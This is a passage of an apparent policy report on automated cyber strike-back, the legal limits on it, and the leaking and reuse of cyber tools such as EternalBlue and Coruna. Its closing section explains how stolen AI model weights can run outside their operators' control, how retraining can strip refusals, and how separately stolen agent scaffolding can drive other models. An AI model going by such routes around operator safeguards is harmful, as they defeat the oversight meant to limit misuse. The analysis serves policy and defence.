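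The most basic problem is attribution. Snowden pointed out that somebody in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States might then hit a Russian hospital. Attackers also plant false evidence in their tools. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics imitated the work of North Korean hackers, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. Investigators needed time and information from outside the affected network to detect the deception, and an automatic system would have neither if it had to respond within seconds.

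Correct attribution would not make the response lawful. Haataja works through the example of an imaginary system called Chaos, which protects state A and responds to an operation from state B. For a forceful response in self-defence, Chaos would have to establish four things:

1. State B is responsible for the operation, both as a matter of fact and under international law.
2. The operation amounts to an armed attack, which for most states means that its scale and effects resemble those of a serious physical attack.
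3. Force is necessary because blocking the traffic would not stop the operation and peaceful means are unavailable.
4. The response is proportionate.

Programmers could turn some of these judgements into rules, such as a threshold for physical damage, but others depend on politics. Whether diplomacy might still work, for example, depends on relations between the two governments and perhaps on a telephone call that morning. State A would remain responsible for unlawful damage it did not intend.

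Urgency does not by itself justify an automatic strike abroad. George Brandis, then Australia's attorney-general, argued that a state may act before an attack if it would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself. He gave the example of a cyber operation that could begin in a split second and kill many people. Even in such a case, a defender who finds the hostile software in advance can usually delete it or disconnect the machine. If either would prevent the attack, force is not necessary and the strike has no legal basis.

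Haataja concludes that automatic strike-back carries a higher legal risk than a planned offensive operation, although states describe strike-back as defence. Planners of an offensive operation usually know the target and expected effects beforehand, whereas a strike-back system has to work them out during an attack, from evidence the attacker may have manipulated. Geographic limits on such a system could also fail. According to Markovic, the PaperCut attacker had a list of 28 countries to avoid, but GreyNoise found victims in several of them, including Russia and China.

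Two strike-back systems could also react to each other. Suppose each is designed to return as much harm as its owner suffered, but overestimates that harm by 10%. The twentieth reply would do about 6.7 times as much harm as the first attack, and the fiftieth about 117 times as much. If each reply takes two seconds, the fiftieth comes 100 seconds after the first attack, before a person could finish a three-minute review. Real systems would probably run out of reachable targets, but they might do serious damage first.

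One side could stop this escalation on its own. If its system returned only half the harm it calculated, the harm would shrink by about 40% with every pair of replies. A limit on the number of replies would also stop it. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped to drive American share prices down within minutes. The fall in a major futures contract ended after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. No comparable body can pause the systems of two hostile states, so each state must build a pause into its own.

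### Comparison with missile defence

Armed forces have long used weapons that select and fire at incoming missiles automatically. Warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, and some tanks carry launchers that intercept rockets. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and appears 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds, which leaves the crew no time to discuss each shot. The crew decides when to switch the weapon to automatic, watches it while it operates and can switch it off.

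US Directive 3000.09 exempts such weapons from senior-level approval if operators supervise them and they protect crewed vehicles, ships or staffed bases against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. They may not select people as targets. Their setting is bounded because they have a short range, stay with their crew and fire at things flying fast towards them, which very few civilian objects do.

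Even with crews watching, one ship's defence can accidentally set off another's, including within the same navy. In February 1991, the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips, to confuse an Iraqi missile. A Phalanx gun on the nearby frigate USS *Jarrett* fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*.

Isolating one's own machines is urgent and limited in reach, like missile defence, but an intruder is much harder to recognise than a missile. Someone who logs in with a stolen password looks like an employee, so software will produce far more false alarms. A network defence also has to run all the time, while a ship's crew can leave a Phalanx off until they expect an attack. Nobody can watch a screen attentively for a year, so approving categories of action in advance, capping what the software can do and reviewing its actions later have to replace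 some of the supervision that a crew provides on a ship.

The physical equivalent of strike-back is counter-battery fire. A radar tracks an incoming shell, calculates the position of the gun that fired it and passes this to friendly artillery. The radar can do this because the shell's path leads back to the gun. A cyberattack can be followed back only to the last machine the attacker used, and the attacker can choose one in a neutral country or a hospital.

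Work's argument from reaction time is much stronger for isolation than for retaliation. A few minutes' delay in isolating a machine may let an intruder reach the rest of the network. Once the defender has isolated it, retaliation can usually wait hours or days while people establish who was responsible. If isolation fails and people are in immediate danger, a commander may need to respond within minutes. Officials can prepare by examining particular enemy servers beforehand and deciding who may order a strike on them, so that a person can still make the final decision quickly.

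## Leaked, stolen and copied cyber tools

Every safeguard discussed so far depends on the people who ordered a cyber tool also being the ones who use it. If somebody else gets a copy, the tool may work as its makers intended, but against targets they never chose. The lists of elements do not cover this loss of control, probably because firing a conventional weapon such as a missile rarely gives anyone else a working copy.

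### Why a stolen tool is unlike a captured missile

*The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) contrasts the theft of a cyber weapon with the theft of an American nuclear submarine. If a foreign group stole a submarine, everybody would soon hear about it. But a thief can email a cyber weapon to another continent, and only a few people may ever know.

The owner of a cyber tool may not know that it has been stolen, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. A stolen missile, by contrast, would be missing from its depot. Copies also cost nothing, so one theft can supply a thousand users, whereas a captured missile can be used only once.

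Using a cyber tool can also give the adversary a copy of it. A missile normally destroys itself on impact, but a cyber tool has to run on the adversary's computer, where defenders may record it. If each operation has a 2% chance of giving the target a usable copy, the chance that at least one of 50 independent operations does so is about 64%.

A thief can reuse just part of a stolen cyber tool. The most valuable part is often the exploit, the code that uses a software flaw to get into a machine. An exploit for a zero-day, a flaw with no patch yet, works on every machine with that flaw, and the thief can attach a new payload to it.

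### Theft from the owner: EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly used EternalBlue, a Windows exploit, for five years. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* repeats a former official's remark that the intelligence it produced was "unreal". In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered to auction files it had taken from the Equation Group, the security industry's name for hackers widely believed to be an NSA unit. Fortune (2017) reported that many people believed the Shadow Brokers were a front for the Russian government.

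| Date | Event | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers announce their auction | – |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft patches the flaw after a warning from the NSA | 0 |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry uses it to spread | 59 |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya uses it to spread | 105 |

The warning gave Microsoft enough time to write a patch, but not everyone had installed it when WannaCry began. If the median patching time was 87 days, as Moody's found, more than half of the affected computers would still have been exposed at that point.

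Critics thought the NSA had waited too long to disclose the flaw. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) argues that the agency seriously considered disclosure only when it could no longer prevent a leak, although some of its staff had worried about the exploit's power well before that. The agency had a reason to wait, since telling Microsoft would end a very productive source of intelligence. But the exploit produced so much intelligence because a great many computers had the flaw, which also made a leak very dangerous.

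The makers of WannaCry and NotPetya used the NSA's tools only to break into computers and wrote their own payloads, so any limits in the NSA's payloads made no difference.

### Sale by an insider: the Trenchant case

Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools. Over three years he stole eight exploit components that the company meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. His employer lost $35 million. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 and was sentenced in February 2026.

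Williams signed contracts with the broker, which also promised him regular payments for follow-on support. Unlike someone who downloads a public leak, a buyer with support can ask the seller why an exploit has stopped working. A secret sale may also give buyers more time to use the exploits, because nobody warns the maker of the flawed software until the theft is discovered.

The broker, known as Operation Zero, openly advertises exploits to customers that include the Russian government. According to the US Treasury, quoted by MeriTalk, Operation Zero resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. The United States imposed sanctions on the day of the sentence, which may deter further sales but cannot retrieve the copies already sold. Baker McKenzie notes that this was the first use of a 2023 US law on the theft of trade secrets.

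### Recovery from use: Buckeye and Jian

On 31 March 2016, a Chinese espionage group called Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong with a version of an Equation Group implant, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published the tools. An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that the group installed the implant with its own exploit tool, which combined two Windows flaws. The Equation Group's exploits used one of them. The other was a zero-day that Symantec reported to Microsoft in September 2018.

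Symantec thinks Buckeye may have rebuilt the American tool from captured network traffic, perhaps recorded during an Equation Group attack on Buckeye. Two details fit this explanation. Buckeye's version of the implant differed from the one the Shadow Brokers leaked, and the group never used the Equation Group's framework for managing its tools, so it had probably obtained only a few pieces. Symantec considers a poorly secured server or a disloyal insider less likely. CERT-EU, the computer emergency team for EU institutions, said in its summary of the findings that it was unknown how Buckeye got the tool.

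Buckeye then improved its exploit tool, which by September 2016 also worked on 64-bit computers. The group disappeared in mid-2017, but someone kept using the tool until at least September 2018. The Equation Group may therefore have unintentionally supplied two successive users.

Itkin and Cohen, researchers at the security company Check Point, found an earlier case. APT31, another Chinese group, had an exploit that the researchers call Jian, which gives an intruder who has already broken into a Windows computer full control of it. Jian collected many details about each computer's version of Windows but used only three, as if its makers had copied code from a larger system. The researchers searched for an unusual table in the code and found the same table in files the Shadow Brokers had leaked.

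The American original dated from 2013 or earlier. APT31 copied it in 2014 and used the copy from at least 2015 until Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017. The incident-response team of Lockheed Martin, an American arms manufacturer, had reported the exploit, which suggests that APT31 may have used it against an American target.

Itkin and Cohen have strong evidence that APT31 had the exploit files themselves, in both 32-bit and 64-bit versions, and did not reconstruct them from network traffic. The group might have found the files on a computer the Americans had broken into, or stolen them from an American server. Jian is therefore firm evidence that APT31 copied an American tool, but weaker evidence that it could do so because the Americans had used the tool.

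### Coruna and the second-hand market

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a kit of 23 iPhone exploits through three users in a single year. A customer of a commercial surveillance company had part of it in February 2025. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used it against visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals in China were running it on fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency. Google does not know how the kit changed hands, but suspects an active market for second-hand exploits.

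Nobody has confirmed who built Coruna. The phone-security company iVerify attributes it to the United States in an executive brief, *Coruna Exploit* (2026), and believes that somebody later leaked or stole it. iVerify co-founder Rocky Cole was more careful in Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026), calling an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet". His evidence includes the quality of the code and the comments native English speakers wrote in it, but both would also fit developers in several other countries.

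Kaspersky (2026) compared the code with that used in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that had infected its employees' iPhones. It concluded that the same author wrote the core exploits in both, but did not name the author. The Russian government blames the United States for Triangulation, and the NSA declined to comment on the allegation, according to CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack*. The evidence linking the two tools to each other is therefore much stronger than the evidence linking them to the United States.

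iVerify estimated in March that Coruna had affected at least 42,000 devices. Apple had patched one of its main flaws in January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit, so many victims were probably people who had not updated their phones.

A second kit, DarkSword, spread even faster. Researchers disclosed it in March 2026, and a newer version was on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, according to *An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026). Criminals have since built a distribution business around both kits. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes a group that wrote neither kit but delivered them through online advertisements in more than 47 countries between May and November. The group's software checks each visitor's version of the iPhone operating system and selects the kit that works on it.

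### Which safeguards survive copying

A limit inside a tool binds new users only if they cannot remove it or do not want to. Much depends on whether they have the source code or only what landed on an infected machine:

| Safeguard | Thief has only a captured copy | Thief has the source code |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Can edit it out or set the clock back | Can delete it |
| Check of place, network or equipment | Can usually edit it out | Can delete it |
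| Payload locked to one configuration | Cannot read the payload without a matching machine | Can read it |
| Remote abort | May still obey the owner, if it contacts the owner's server | Can substitute another server and key |
| Essential parts kept on the owner's servers | Lacks those parts | May have those too |

Removing a check takes some skill, as the many broken variants of WannaCry showed. It deters a careless criminal more than a state.

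Restrictions on a tool's targets can disappear when the tool changes hands, as happened with Coruna. The suspected Russian group delivered it only to selected iPhone users in one location, while the criminals delivered it regardless of location. The original developers could not have prevented this through the exploits' own code, because whoever runs the website that delivers the exploits decides which visitors receive them.

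The complete kit that Google recovered from the criminals still had one check, which stopped it if a phone was in Lockdown Mode, Apple's high-security setting, or if the user was browsing privately. The criminals presumably had no reason to remove this check, since it made researchers less likely to catch them. Thieves would have no such reason to keep a safeguard that protects only civilians.

The Gauss malware encrypted its payload so that only a machine with a particular configuration could unlock it. This protects against reuse by strangers better than an expiry date or an ordinary check of the machine's configuration. It protects least against the intended target, the adversary most likely to recover the tool after it is used, because the target owns the matching machine and can watch the payload unlock and copy it.

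Locking the payload also leaves the rest of the tool exposed. Coruna's criminal users ran a payload that searched phones for bank details and cryptocurrency wallet recovery phrases and wrote log messages in Chinese. Google would not have expected such a payload from a surveillance company. The criminals, or whoever supplied them, had kept the exploits and changed the tool's purpose. Designers could lock the exploits too, but an exploit usually has to run before the tool can examine the machine closely enough to calculate a key.

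Keeping parts of the tool on the owner's servers reduces what a target can capture, though it does not protect against an insider like Williams. In February 2025, Google recovered only some of Coruna's exploits, because the kit sent each phone only those that suited its model and software. Google learned the kit's name and the code names of its exploits only after a criminal user deployed a version meant for testing.

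### Storing tools, disclosing flaws and warning after a theft

Owners can also take precautions outside the tool itself. They can divide an exploit among teams so that few people hold a working whole, require two people to approve every export, and mark each copy so that they can trace a leaked copy to its source. These rules have to apply to senior staff, since Williams ran the business he stole from, and to companies. Vignard observed in 2017 that private firms do most of the research on both cyber technology and autonomy, whereas the elements of human control mainly address armed forces.

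Using a tool less often and on fewer machines gives defenders fewer chances to copy it. A cap on self-propagation therefore protects the tool's secrecy as well as bystanders. Stuxnet, which spread on its own, left a copy on each of about 100,000 computers.

The strongest measure is for the tool's owner to disclose the flaw to the software's maker. If the maker patches it, every copy of the exploit stops working on updated machines, including copies the owner does not know about. The owner of a stolen missile cannot disable it by warning the people it threatens. In March 2017, Microsoft patched a flaw that Buckeye's tool relied on, more than two years before Symantec reported that the group had the tool.

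Disclosure disables the owner's exploit too, so governments weigh case by case whether to report a flaw or keep it. United States agencies do this through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An agency may reasonably keep a flaw that few civilian machines have and that others are unlikely to find. The Buckeye and Jian cases make it less safe to assume that others won't find the flaw, because a rival can acquire the exploit by watching it work. A decision to keep a flaw should therefore lapse after a fixed period or number of operations unless the agency justifies it again.

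Once the owner of an exploit knows it has been stolen, there is little reason to keep the flaw secret, because the thief already has the exploit. The owner should tell the software's maker at once, and can tell the public how serious the flaw is as soon as a patch exists. The NSA did tell Microsoft about the flaw behind EternalBlue, but International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack* faults the agency for not making the danger clear to the public. A public warning before the patch might have helped other attackers find the flaw, but this objection was much weaker between the patch's release on 14 March 2017 and the WannaCry attack on 12 May.

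Even a timely warning protects only people who act on it. In December 2026, WhatsApp said it would require users of vulnerable iPhones to update, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026). A company can require updates more easily from users of a messaging app than from hospitals that use a scanner, whose maker may have to approve each update.

### Stolen models and agents

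A thief can steal two parts of an AI agent. One is the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. The other is the surrounding software, which gives the model its instructions, tools and memory and connects it to other agents.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on any computers that are powerful enough, so the original operators can no longer stop it by switching off their servers. Further training can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The software that blocks actions on unlisted machines is separate from the weights, so a thief who takes only the weights can run the model without it.

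The software around an agent's model is smaller than the model's weights and easier to steal, and it works with other models. Attackers already use cheap open models, whose weights anyone can download. A criminal group that stole a military agent's instructions and tools could use them with one of these models. The resulting agent would probably be less capable than the original, but the group would not need to steal any weights.

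Model weights are easier to guard than exploits in one respect, their size. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 500 gigabytes. A thief could copy it in about 67 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the owner limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the transfer would take about 46 days, leaving time to notice it. An exploit the size of a photograph would take only seconds to copy at either speed. Limiting traffic also doesn't stop someone who can carry a disk out of the building.

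How operators deploy an agent determines what its target can capture. If the model stays on the operators' servers, defenders can recover only small programs and a record of the agent's actions. In a network with no outside connection, each copy has to carry its own model, and defenders who seize a machine running the agent get the model too. The US Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to work in such networks. Designers could encrypt the model or have it delete itself when it detects tampering, but the defenders own the computer that has to decrypt the model to run it.

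Disclosure also helps less when the stolen tool is a model that can find new flaws. A vendor can stop an exploit by patching the flaw it depends on, but no single patch would stop the model. The organization it was stolen from could run the same model on widely used software and report the flaws it finds, hoping vendors patch them before the thief uses them. That would be slow and expensive, and the thief would need only an occasional flaw that had not yet been patched.

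### Human control or custody

The case for treating leaked, stolen and copied tools as part of human control rests on the purpose of that control, which is for people to limit a weapon's use of force and answer for it. The owners of EternalBlue could do neither after it leaked in April 2017. Article 36's framework of accountability includes the people who build and maintain the technology. Margulies's precautions include patches for third parties, so at least one account covers more than the attack itself.

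Others would call it a matter of custody and proliferation. If thieves take rifles from a barracks, the army has failed to guard them, but the theft does not show that its soldiers lacked control when they fired those rifles. The thief is a new user with their own duties, and may control the tool closely. The criminals who adopted Coruna, for example, chose their websites, payload and victims. The legal test for civilian harm also concerns what an attacker expects from a particular attack, which is hard to extend to an independent crime that someone else commits two years later.

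Diplomats have in effect chosen the second arrangement. One of the guiding principles that the parties to the CCW endorsed in 2019 asks states developing or acquiring autonomous weapons to consider physical security and the risks of hacking, acquisition by terrorists and proliferation. A separate principle covers human responsibility for the use of force. Other forums, such as the Pall Mall Process, an international effort to limit abuses by the spyware industry, deal with the trade in hacking tools. Because the talks on autonomous weapons and on cyber security are separate, moving the subject of hacking tools into the weapons talks could leave it with people who know little about exploits.

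The custody view fits theft from storage and sale by an insider, which can happen before anyone has planned an attack. It fits less well when an adversary recovers a tool that was used against it. Releasing the tool places a copy on the adversary's machine, and the person who decides to release it can estimate what the adversary would gain. To limit that gain, a commander can choose an older exploit, leave out the spreading component, or prepare a warning to send to the software's maker on the day defenders discover the tool. Whoever approves the operation should consider the adversary's likely gain alongside expected civilian harm, even if the law does not yet count a copy in enemy hands as part of that harm.
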